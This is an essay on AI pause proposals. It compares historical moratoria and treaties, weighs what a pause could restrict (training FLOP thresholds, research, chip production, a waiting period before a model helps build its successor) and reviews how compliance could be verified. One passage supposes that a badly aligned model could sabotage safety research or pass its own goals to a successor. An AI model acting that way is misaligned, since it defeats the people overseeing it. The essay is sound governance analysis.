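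*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) was about pauses that last too long. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would adopt legal restrictions that had no predictable end and held back advanced AI for more than ten years. Governments could write a ban into law, keep extending a temporary pause, or tighten ordinary regulation until it amounted to a ban. He thought extending a pause would seem natural because a dangerous AI might hide its intentions, so no developer could prove that a new system was safe. The longer a pause lasted, the more people would also fear a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

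His main precedent was Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later abandoned nuclear power. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had postponed the closures only a few months before the accident. The moratorium brought back a policy that a large movement had supported for decades. An AI pause would be most likely to become a permanent ban in the same way if many of its supporters had wanted a ban from the start.

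*Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, separates two ideas that participants often confused. In the first, leading labs use their lead for safety research, which in theory the top lab could do alone. In the second, which he calls a regulatory pause, development stops until social and political preparations are complete. Only the regulatory pause is an interim measure on the way to a lasting regime, so evidence that a lab could usefully pause alone is little help in judging whether a treaty would follow.

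### What people have added since

Alexander returned to the subject in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which a supporter of a pause repeatedly explains that almost nobody wants a unilateral one. The activist group PauseAI, for example, asks for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. This clarifies what campaigners are asking for, but it doesn't answer Belrose's prediction that politicians would give them something narrower.

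Supporters have also become much more specific about what would follow an interim measure. In 2023 the lasting regime was mostly a promise, but Scher and colleagues have since drafted a treaty that countries would reach in stages from present conditions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) partly addresses Barnett's worry by recommending a limit for a fixed period, during which a new organization works out the conditions for safe development. This would give the interim measure a task and a body responsible for it. But Finke points out that developers who expect the limit to lapse could spend the period preparing for a surge.

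Manheim's later essay *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* (2026) uses the pandemic treaty as a precedent to show that talks can begin before anyone knows what the text will say. When the president of the European Council proposed the treaty in 2021, governments had agreed on almost none of its content, and they produced one anyway. But by Manheim's own account it contains no real commitments, so the example also shows that a government can take part in years of talks and promise very little at the end.

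There has been a similar debate about climate engineering. An essay for Just Security concludes that an international moratorium on reflecting sunlight away from the earth would be extremely difficult to agree on. Some supporters want to prevent the technology altogether, while others want good rules for its eventual use, so they would design different moratoria. The essay recommends spreading a norm that deployment is premature, while research continues. The AI coalition is divided in the same way. People who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* because they never want anyone to build superintelligence would judge a pause by different standards from someone like Amodei, who wants to build powerful AI a little later and more safely.

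The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026) doubts that the world still has the political capacity to stop AI development. If so, it hardly matters whether a pause comes before a treaty, because governments could achieve neither. But the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic has strengthened the argument that the facts change while delegates negotiate, since they can no longer expect the frontier to advance at a familiar pace, as they could have in 2023.

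### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded hundreds of nuclear weapons in the open air, and people around the world demanded that they stop. When talks on a test ban opened in late 1958, all three suspended every kind of nuclear test without signing an agreement. Each watched the others with seismographs and with instruments that detect radioactive debris in the air. These methods worked well for explosions in the atmosphere, but could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. Much of the negotiation was about this problem and how many visits to suspicious sites the Soviet Union would allow.

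The moratorium lasted almost three years. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and relations between Washington and Moscow grew worse. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with a long series, which it had clearly prepared during the talks and which included the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States followed within two weeks. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

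The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from a distance. It permits underground tests, and the nuclear powers went on to conduct well over a thousand of them.

Barnett lists this moratorium among those that later became permanent bans, but the governments had abandoned it two years before the treaty, and the treaty covered less than the moratorium had. Herzog and Parson credit test moratoria with signalling a willingness to cooperate and showing that countries could manage without tests. The parties also learned from years of technical argument which kinds of test they could verify. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 probably contributed at least as much to the treaty, because it frightened both leaders into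 wanting an agreement.

In a second round of moratoria, the Soviet Union, France and the United States stopped nuclear testing one after another in 1991 and 1992, and negotiators finished a comprehensive ban in 1996. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. But the moratoria mostly held, even when North Korea tested. When the earlier moratorium ended in 1961, both superpowers still had new designs they badly wanted to try. By the 1990s, the established nuclear powers needed test explosions less because they could maintain their weapons by other means.

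### Missile launchers, 1972 to 1979

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One was a treaty of unlimited duration on missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, was meant to last five years while negotiators worked on a fuller treaty on offensive weapons. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, on land and in submarines, at roughly what each side already had or was building. Satellites could count silos and submarines, and both governments promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. A joint commission dealt with suspected violations.

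The freeze held, and both sides said they would keep observing it after it expired in 1977. But it limited only launchers, and engineers were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. Both countries deployed such missiles, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads while the number of launchers barely changed.

The freeze also left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. American negotiators could accept that for a few years because the United States led in warheads and bombers, but Congress would not accept it permanently and asked that any later treaty give the United States equal numbers. The successor treaty, SALT II, was not signed until June 1979. Six months later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote. The Senate never approved the treaty, though both countries roughly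 kept to its limits until 1986.

The Interim Agreement gave negotiators a baseline and a verification method that later treaties built on, but it also turned a temporary inequality into an obstacle to a lasting agreement. An AI pause would similarly freeze an American lead in compute and models, which Beijing might tolerate for a year but refuse to make permanent.

### Iran's nuclear programme, 2013 to 2015

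Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached an interim deal in November 2013. From January 2014 Iran stopped enriching uranium beyond 5 percent, diluted or converted its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, installed no more centrifuges and halted the main work on a reactor that could have produced plutonium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could visit the two enrichment plants every day. In return Iran received limited sanctions relief, worth roughly seven billion dollars over the first six months. Much of this was Iran's own money, which foreign banks released in instalments.

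Iran remained under pressure after the interim sanctions relief, because the main sanctions on oil and banking stayed in place and it still needed a final agreement to remove them. Critics, above all the Israeli government, had predicted that the relief would take that pressure off. The governments negotiating with Iran also had a reason to continue, since Iran kept its centrifuges and could have restarted its programme. The negotiators missed several deadlines and extended the freeze each time. They finished in July 2015, twenty months after the interim deal, and the freeze stayed in place until the new agreement took effect in January 2016.

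Of the six cases, this is the clearest success for an interim measure that states designed as a bridge. The agreement it led to was less durable. President Obama never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, his successor withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

### The ozone layer, 1985 to 1987

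The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was an interim step that imposed no pause. Negotiators had tried and failed to agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States and several other countries wanted everyone to ban most CFC spray cans, as they had already done. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity like the one it had already adopted.

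Governments agreed to keep working on a protocol. Two months later, in May 1985, British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC consumption at 1986 levels and then required countries to halve it by the end of the century. In 1990 governments replaced the halving with a complete phase-out. Governments report their own production and trade, and the protocol restricts trade with countries that stay outside. Measuring stations provide an independent check. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

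So the CFC freeze was the first step within the lasting agreement. This is the best evidence that a strong regime does not need a pause beforehand, at least when the harm builds up slowly enough to leave thirty months for talks. A commenter on Belrose's essay had offered to bet up to $1,000 that no one could name a powerful or profitable technology that governments had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim named CFCs and human cloning, but conceded that neither was quite what the commenter had in mind. CFCs were useful and profitable, but no country expected to dominate the others by making more of them.

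### Commercial whaling, since 1986

Whaling countries founded the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to manage their industry, and for decades it allowed them to kill more whales than the species could sustain. Herzog and Parson describe how countries opposed to whaling then joined the commission until they had enough votes to stop it. In 1982 the commission set all commercial catch limits to zero, by 25 votes to 7 with 5 abstentions. The moratorium took effect in 1986, and the members were to reconsider it after a scientific report in 1990.

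The report concluded that whalers could safely hunt some stocks under quotas. The majority refused to lift the moratorium until the commission had new procedures to make sure whalers kept to the limits, and talks on those procedures stalled. The chairman of the scientific committee resigned. Many of the moratorium's supporters considered whaling wrong however many whales there were.

Governments mostly report their own catches, and a determined government could legally avoid the rule. Norway objected within the ninety days the convention allows and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan killed thousands of whales under a research exception, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling openly.

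The whaling moratorium has helped whales a good deal, since whalers now kill far fewer than before, but it failed to lead to rules that both sides could accept. It is also the best support for the fear that a temporary ban might become permanent without anyone planning it, although many of those who voted for the moratorium would say they meant it to be permanent.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

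In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genetic material from different organisms, and some worried about what might escape from their laboratories. In July 1974 a committee of a dozen eminent scientists asked colleagues everywhere to put off two types of experiment until they understood the hazards better or could contain them. No law required the delay, and nobody inspected laboratories. Some researchers thought the danger exaggerated, but Herzog and Parson report that all of them complied.

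The international meeting the committee had asked for took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. Participants sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each category with safety measures. Laboratories already used many of these measures for infectious germs. Over the protests of a minority, participants lifted the moratorium for all but two kinds of work. The US National Institutes of Health turned the results into guidelines in 1976. These formally bound only federally funded research, but most biotechnology companies adopted them as well, partly because Congress was considering stricter laws. The institutes began to relax the guidelines within months as the risks turned out to be smaller than people had feared.

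The 1974 pause comes closest to what many AI researchers want from a pause. The main danger then was a leak, and scientists could study containment without doing the risky experiments, an advantage that AI may lack. Herzog and Parson point out that small trials of climate engineering show only part of what a large one would do. Belrose said much the same about alignment research on weak models. Amodei believes that today's models are strong enough to learn from. If so, a pause now could work more like the one in 1974 than a pause in 2023 would have. Nobody yet knows how much of what researchers learn from these models will apply to much stronger ones.

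### Which conditions went with success?

| Case | What stopped | For how long | How anyone checked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | All tests by three countries | Late 1958 to September 1961 | Seismographs and air samples | A record burst of tests, then a partial ban in 1963 |
| SALT I | Additional launchers for long-range missiles | Five years from 1972, then informally | Satellites | SALT II in 1979, which the Senate never approved |
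| Iran | Most growth in uranium enrichment | January 2014 to January 2016 | Daily access for international inspectors | Full agreement in 2015, which the US left in 2018 |
| Ozone | Nothing until the protocol | Thirty months of talks without a freeze | National reports and air measurements, under the protocol | Binding cuts, then a phase-out |
| Whaling | Commercial whaling, with exceptions | Since 1986 | Mostly governments' own reports | Deadlock, with much less whaling |
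| Recombinant DNA | Two types of experiment | July 1974 to February 1975 | Scientists' own community | Safety guidelines in 1976, later relaxed |

The interim measures with Iran and among the biologists led most directly to a further agreement. In both cases the participants broadly agreed on what the pause was for and had a specific task to finish. They also remained under pressure. Iran still faced sanctions, and the biologists knew that Congress might act if they didn't. Members of the World Trade Organization had less pressure to reach an agreement, because most of them lost nothing by putting their quarrel aside. For AI, this suggests withholding something important, such as access to advanced chips, until the lasting agreement is complete.

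Scope also mattered. SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, and the competition moved to the number of warheads on each missile. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage a similar shift to post-training. A pause that leaves out a capable country has a related problem, because that country can continue the work, as France did when it tested a nuclear weapon during the other nuclear powers' testing moratorium.

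Strict verification had no simple relationship to success. Biologists complied without inspectors because few of them stood to gain much from a few months' head start and their colleagues would have noticed violations. Iran and the six powers deeply distrusted each other, so they needed daily visits by inspectors. Frontier AI has few leading laboratories, as early genetic engineering did, but the money and military advantage at stake make it much more like the Iranian case.

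The cases count most strongly against the claim that a collapsed pause discredits later rules. The test moratorium collapsed badly, yet the treaty came two years later. This is only one case, however, and the treaty needed a crisis that nearly led to nuclear war. The fear that a pause will never end has better support. Besides whaling, Herzog and Parson describe a voluntary moratorium on dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea, which governments adopted in 1983 while experts assessed the risk. The experts reached no clear conclusion and Russia kept dumping, but the parties made the ban binding in 1993 anyway. In both cases, a determined group had opposed the activity on principle from the beginning.

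None of this proves that the interim measures caused what followed. Governments accept a freeze when they are already inclined to make a deal, so freezes and deals would often appear together even if the freeze contributed nothing. Six cases are also very few, and people who write about AI chose them because they are famous or seem relevant. A different choice would give a different impression. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 came after NATO refused to freeze its plans and deployed new missiles in Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out, came back, and agreed to abolish that whole class of missile. Someone who started from that case might conclude that pressure produces treaties and that pausing wastes that pressure.

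The largest difference is how fast the technology improves. Barnett cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed to reach a given performance in computer vision halves about every nine months. If frontier AI improved at that rate and a pause limited only the FLOP in each training run, then after twenty months, the length of the Iran talks, better algorithms would let a run at the limit match one that would have needed nearly five times as much compute at the start. The estimate is uncertain and comes from one branch of AI, but even at half that rate, the effective compute allowed under the limit would more than double during the talks. SALT I is the nearest parallel, since missiles also became more dangerous under a limit that both sides kept, and its successor took seven years.

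## What would a pause forbid?

An AI pause that restricts the wrong thing could hold and still achieve little, as the missile freeze of 1972 did. Supporters of a pause have not agreed on what it should restrict. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) complains that when people talk about pacing AI, "no one knows what that means." He expects policymakers to choose a flawed mechanism if nobody works out a better one first.

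There are six main candidates, and each has a serious weakness.

| What the pause restricts | How well it tracks danger | How easily others can check it | Useful work it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Roughly, and less well every year | Fairly easily, since big runs need thousands of chips | New large models, harmless ones included |
| Measured capability | Best in principle, but nobody can measure it before training | With difficulty, since a developer can aim for a low score | Little below the limit |
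| All new training | Well for new models, poorly for research done by existing ones | Fairly easily at large sites | Repairs, specialized models, much safety research |
| Research on algorithms | Closely | With great difficulty | Work in neighbouring parts of computer science |
| Use of AI to build its successor | Closely, if self-improvement is the main danger | With difficulty, since it looks like ordinary programming | Some of the labs' own productivity |
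| Chip production | Loosely, and after a delay | Easily, since few factories can do it | Growth in every use of AI |

### Why most proposals count operations

Governments worry about what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer a rule that limits this directly. They settled for a limit on the number of operations used in training, because an engineer can estimate that number from the plan for the run. Nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and testing it afterwards is too late if the rule is meant to prevent the model from existing.

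Capability tests can still play a supporting role. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest making each company spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves 5 percent for everything else. The government would raise or lower these shares according to how fast measured capabilities were rising. Some test questions would be secret so that developers couldn't train for them. Because auditors can't reliably tell safety research from work that makes models stronger, the company would instead have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share, and few companies would give away their best capability research.

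The same group also describes a ceiling on risk itself, for example less than 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that ceiling for a year would run a total risk of about 11 percent, which few governments would knowingly approve. No assessor can measure such a risk to within a percentage point. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal regime if it is run well, because it would reward safer methods directly, but they warn that it is more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Lifland has since said that, for now, such judgements should not set the pace of AI development.

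A ban on all new training avoids these measurement problems, because nobody would need to define "frontier" or choose a threshold. The simplest version would require companies to devote all their compute to serving customers, so a lab could not use its own models to do research either. But the lab also couldn't retrain a model to fix a security flaw, and safety researchers who train small models to study how bad behaviour arises would have to stop. Lifland and colleagues therefore treat the ban as a stopgap until subtler rules are ready. It also has a loophole, because a customer could pay to use a model for AI research.

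### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and must accept monitoring. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens of text would fall just under the lower threshold. A model with 40 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens would fall just under the upper one.

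The upper limit is a hundredth of what the largest runs probably used in 2025. It is also below the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that year. The draft would therefore set new training back several years rather than freeze it at its current scale. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a limit below the existing maximum, since the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships to meet it. Under the draft, though, existing models would stay in use, and for some time they would be stronger than any new model a developer could legally train from scratch.

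A developer could also improve one of those strong old models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download some of them. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models.

People could cross a threshold in secret, so the draft also limits unmonitored hardware. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, outside a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. Chips in different rooms or buildings count as one cluster if fast connections link them or they work on the same job.

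An H100 can perform at most 989 × 10¹² operations a second at the standard precision. Sixteen can perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶, so they would need at least 632,000 seconds, a little over a week, to perform 10²² operations. Real training runs don't reach a chip's top speed, so the right-hand column assumes 40 percent of it.

| Training run | 16 chips at full speed | 16 chips at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 7 days | 18 days |
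| 10²³ FLOP (limit for existing models) | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for new models) | 2 years | 5 years |

The chip limit makes the ban on large new models fairly hard to evade. Someone cheating with sixteen chips would need years to train one, and by then it would compare poorly with models already in use. The limit on further training of existing models is much easier to evade. A small company could download a strong model and exceed 10²³ FLOP of further training within half a year on uninspected hardware. Because so much progress now comes from post-training, this limit may be the weakest of the draft's numbers.

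For the runs in the middle, developers would have to submit all their training code and data beforehand. The Coalition Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a halt if it saw worrying abilities. Watching these runs would also show the body how much ability developers were getting from a given number of operations, which it would need to know to adjust the limits.

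### How a fixed threshold weakens

Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and data cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at a fixed legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would, after *t* years, achieve what takes 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP today. It would match a run of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP today after 15 months, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP after a little over four years.

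The threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and others of language models released up to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The fourfold drift could therefore take anywhere from 10 to 28 months. Their data also predate the models that now do a good deal of AI research. If the pace of algorithmic progress has doubled since, the drift would take less than 8 months. A pause would slow the drift somewhat, because researchers usually test new methods by training models with them, and they could no longer do that at large scale.

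Averages also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to the same analysis. That is about two years' progress at the average rate. If progress were steady, the parties could see the limit weakening and lower it in time, but an invention on that scale during a pause might weaken it without warning.

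The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall to keep the same protection, from sixteen chips to five after a year, two after two years and one after about two and a half. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and write that it would be wrong in any case.

### Restricting research

This drift is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as computing power. Scher and colleagues also worry that someone might find an approach that is quite different from today's neural networks and needs far fewer chips. Inspectors would then learn very little from counting chips.

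They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but offer three reassurances. The ban would cover work on more capable general models, but not on narrow applications. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. And governments already restrict some research on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The proposed enforcement measures strengthen the objection from free inquiry. *Article IX* of MIRI's online treaty draft would have each country set up an agency to penalize restricted research and give scientists a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. International staff could interview researchers and place auditors in organizations that used to do AI research. They could also track the jobs and whereabouts of people who once worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields,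 so a statistician could come under surveillance without having broken any rule. A note to the article suggests that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after other publications printed much the same information. The disclosure did little harm because building a bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to get. Using a better training method requires only chips, which many people already have.

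Critics can also complain that nobody would know exactly what the ban covered. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no one can safely test. For training, the drafters therefore presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. They have no comparable numerical limit for research. The draft's list of frontier methods runs from network designs to ways of choosing data, and much of it overlaps with ordinary statistics and software engineering. Scher and colleagues concede that even their definition of AI may be too broad and might need rewording to exclude spellcheckers. They kept it broad because researchers could get around a narrow definition by inventing a kind of AI it didn't cover.

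The line between permitted and forbidden work is hardest to draw within safety research. Training models on human ratings of their answers began largely as an alignment technique, but it also helped turn language models into useful commercial products. An official applying the ban in the late 2010s would have had to guess whether it would become a safety technique or a way to build better products.

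Scher and colleagues are probably right that a halt lasting decades cannot work without some control over algorithms. The case for such control is much weaker for a pause of a year or so. Algorithms improve about threefold in that time, and the parties could allow for this by setting a lower limit at the start, which would avoid the most intrusive part of the scheme.

### Stopping chip production

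Governments could also halt the production of AI chips while leaving research alone. This is the easiest option to check, because most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, mainly from one company, TSMC. It would also prevent a hardware overhang.

A restriction on new AI chips would do nothing at first about the chips already in data centres, which are enough to train stronger models for years. It would hold back hospitals and schools that want to run existing models as much as it would hold back frontier labs. The rule would also need to define an AI chip, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear line between these chips and others. Gamers' graphics cards, for example, can also train models.

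A more drastic version would destroy existing chips too. A country that then broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, instead of just switching its data centres back to training. Scher and colleagues decided against this option because people would lose the AI services they already use. Their draft allows chip production to continue if inspectors can track each new chip.

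### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

In his November essay, Amodei proposes almost the reverse of the MIRI draft. He would let training continue and restrict one use of the finished model. After developing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

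The rule targets the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A 60-day wait limits the loop to about six cycles a year, and a 90-day wait to about four, however fast the models become. The rule therefore does little to slow companies while they take months to develop each generation. It would matter most if AI could otherwise produce a better successor every week or two.

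The wait would also give testers time with a new model before the company relied on it for research. A badly aligned model could sabotage safety work or pass its own goals to its successor, and the wait would delay its chance to do so.

Companies could dispute what the wording covers. Amodei points out that they have used AI for years to filter data and to speed up calculations on their chips, and an auditor would have to decide which of these tasks make future models more capable. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a simpler rule. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model, and could then use that version only for safety tests until the waiting period ended. Auditors would not have to judge the purpose of each piece of work. To stop a company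 from advancing in many steps, each too small to count, auditors would compare every new version with the last one that had completed the waiting period.

Even under this stricter form, the developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang deliberately allowed this because a ban on training would lead companies to submit fewer versions for testing, and improved algorithms would accumulate until training resumed.

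During a waiting period, companies could still buy more chips and start larger training runs. Their researchers could also keep working with the previous model, which is why the estimated delays are so short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and found that superintelligence would arrive about four months later, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland, whose group built the forecasting model, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, which favors the proposal.

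Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. But the basic point doesn't depend on the model, because a company whose researchers always have an assistant two or three months out of date is still moving quickly. Amodei had argued in September for gaining a year or two, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal would not achieve this.

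The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's own trial of the idea is even shorter, at 14 days. Häggström finds it almost too inadequate for words. He has revised his comparison with a car near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks Amodei would slow the car from 90 km/h to 85.

One remedy is a longer wait. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier. Another remedy is to limit the compute used for that research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute to make models more capable. They would cap that share at 15 percent. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, their term for runaway self-improvement,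 by a year. They expect this to be too little on its own, and want governments to use the year to set up a lasting regime. Like a FLOP threshold, the cap would weaken over time, because 15 percent of a growing stock of chips allows more research each year.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) narrowly prefer a compute cap to a deployment lag, but would ideally combine them. The cap slows research immediately, while the lag does more in the long run. Neither would achieve much if a company could move the forbidden work to chips unknown to auditors. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit short of switching the chips off, including a deployment lag, needs audited records of what the chips are doing.

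## How could each side check that the other had stopped?

Audited records would cover only the chips that auditors know about. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country uses its declared chips only as the rules allow, and also check whether it has secret ones. The second task is harder because inspectors can prove a breach by finding one hidden data centre, but can't prove that none exists, however many sites they inspect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists this asymmetry among the challenges of checking AI agreements.

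In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification that are largely independent, so a cheat who defeats one still has to get past the others. One layer is security features inside the chips, two are monitoring devices that inspectors attach from outside, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Much of this equipment does not exist yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but that inspectors with physical access to data centres can often do without these methods.

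| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What a rival learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Clusters the owner admits to | Anything left out | Where the chips are, and how many | Now |
| Sales records | Chips sold openly | Smuggled and resold chips | Who buys what, secret agencies included | Now, with gaps |
| Satellites and power data | Large sites | Small or scattered sites | Little it couldn't photograph anyway | Now |
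| Factory monitoring | New chips | Chips already sold | Output and manufacturing skill | Soon, where governments cooperate |
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips that arrive, leave or switch on | What the software is doing | Layout and security of the site | Now |
| Limits on connections | Training spread over many chips | Training within a small group of chips | Very little | After minor engineering |
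| Checks on workloads | Training disguised as other work | Data that bypasses the monitors | Code and models, unless the method hides them | One to two years at best |
| Mechanisms inside chips | Location and use of each chip | Older or hacked chips | Depends on the design | Two to five years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and research | Small, loyal teams | Whatever the staff know | Now, given legal protection |

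### Finding the chips that already exist

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, listing the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers. The country would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that a government couldn't write off working chips as scrap.

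Inspectors would then compare the register with sales records from chip designers, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from companies that build servers. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace at some point. But a sales record shows only the first buyer, who may have resold the chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese AI compute. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 of these, and Epoch AI inferred the rest.

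Large sites are conspicuous because of their size, their heat and the power lines that feed them. An H100 chip draws 700 watts. If the rest of the server and the cooling need as much again, 10,000 chips require about 14 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites of that size, are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They also suggest visiting aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to disguise a data centre.

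Researchers without security clearances can already do some of this checking. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI staff map American sites from satellite images and building permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one independent check among several. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, enough power for about 70,000 H100s, so intelligence agencies would have to detect these smaller sites much more reliably.

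The draft's timetable for finding clusters closely follows the time each would need to break its main training limit:

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Inspectors should have found it by | Time it needs for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

These dates are targets that nobody has tried to meet. They also depend on each cluster working alone. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one model together over long-distance connections, so they would rather trace chips than search for suspicious buildings.

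### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip through fabrication, packaging and assembly until technicians installed it in a declared data centre. Under the draft, a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

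The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. For thirteen years, it let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray large vehicles but not enter the plant. Chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles, so inspectors would have to work inside the chip factories. An American inspector in a Chinese chip factory would learn how far China had come in replacing foreign technology. Beijing has strong reason to hide this while Washington restricts its access to that technology.

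### Putting inspectors on site

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres immediately to count the chips, install cameras and make sure that no chips left. A single visit would achieve little, because the chips could be moved afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* recounts a claim by unnamed sources that smugglers set up data centres outside China, waited for them to pass inspection, then took them apart and carried the servers across the border in suitcases. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters". Even if the claim is false, it illustrates why the draft requires continuous monitoring, which the International Atomic Energy Agency already carries out at nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

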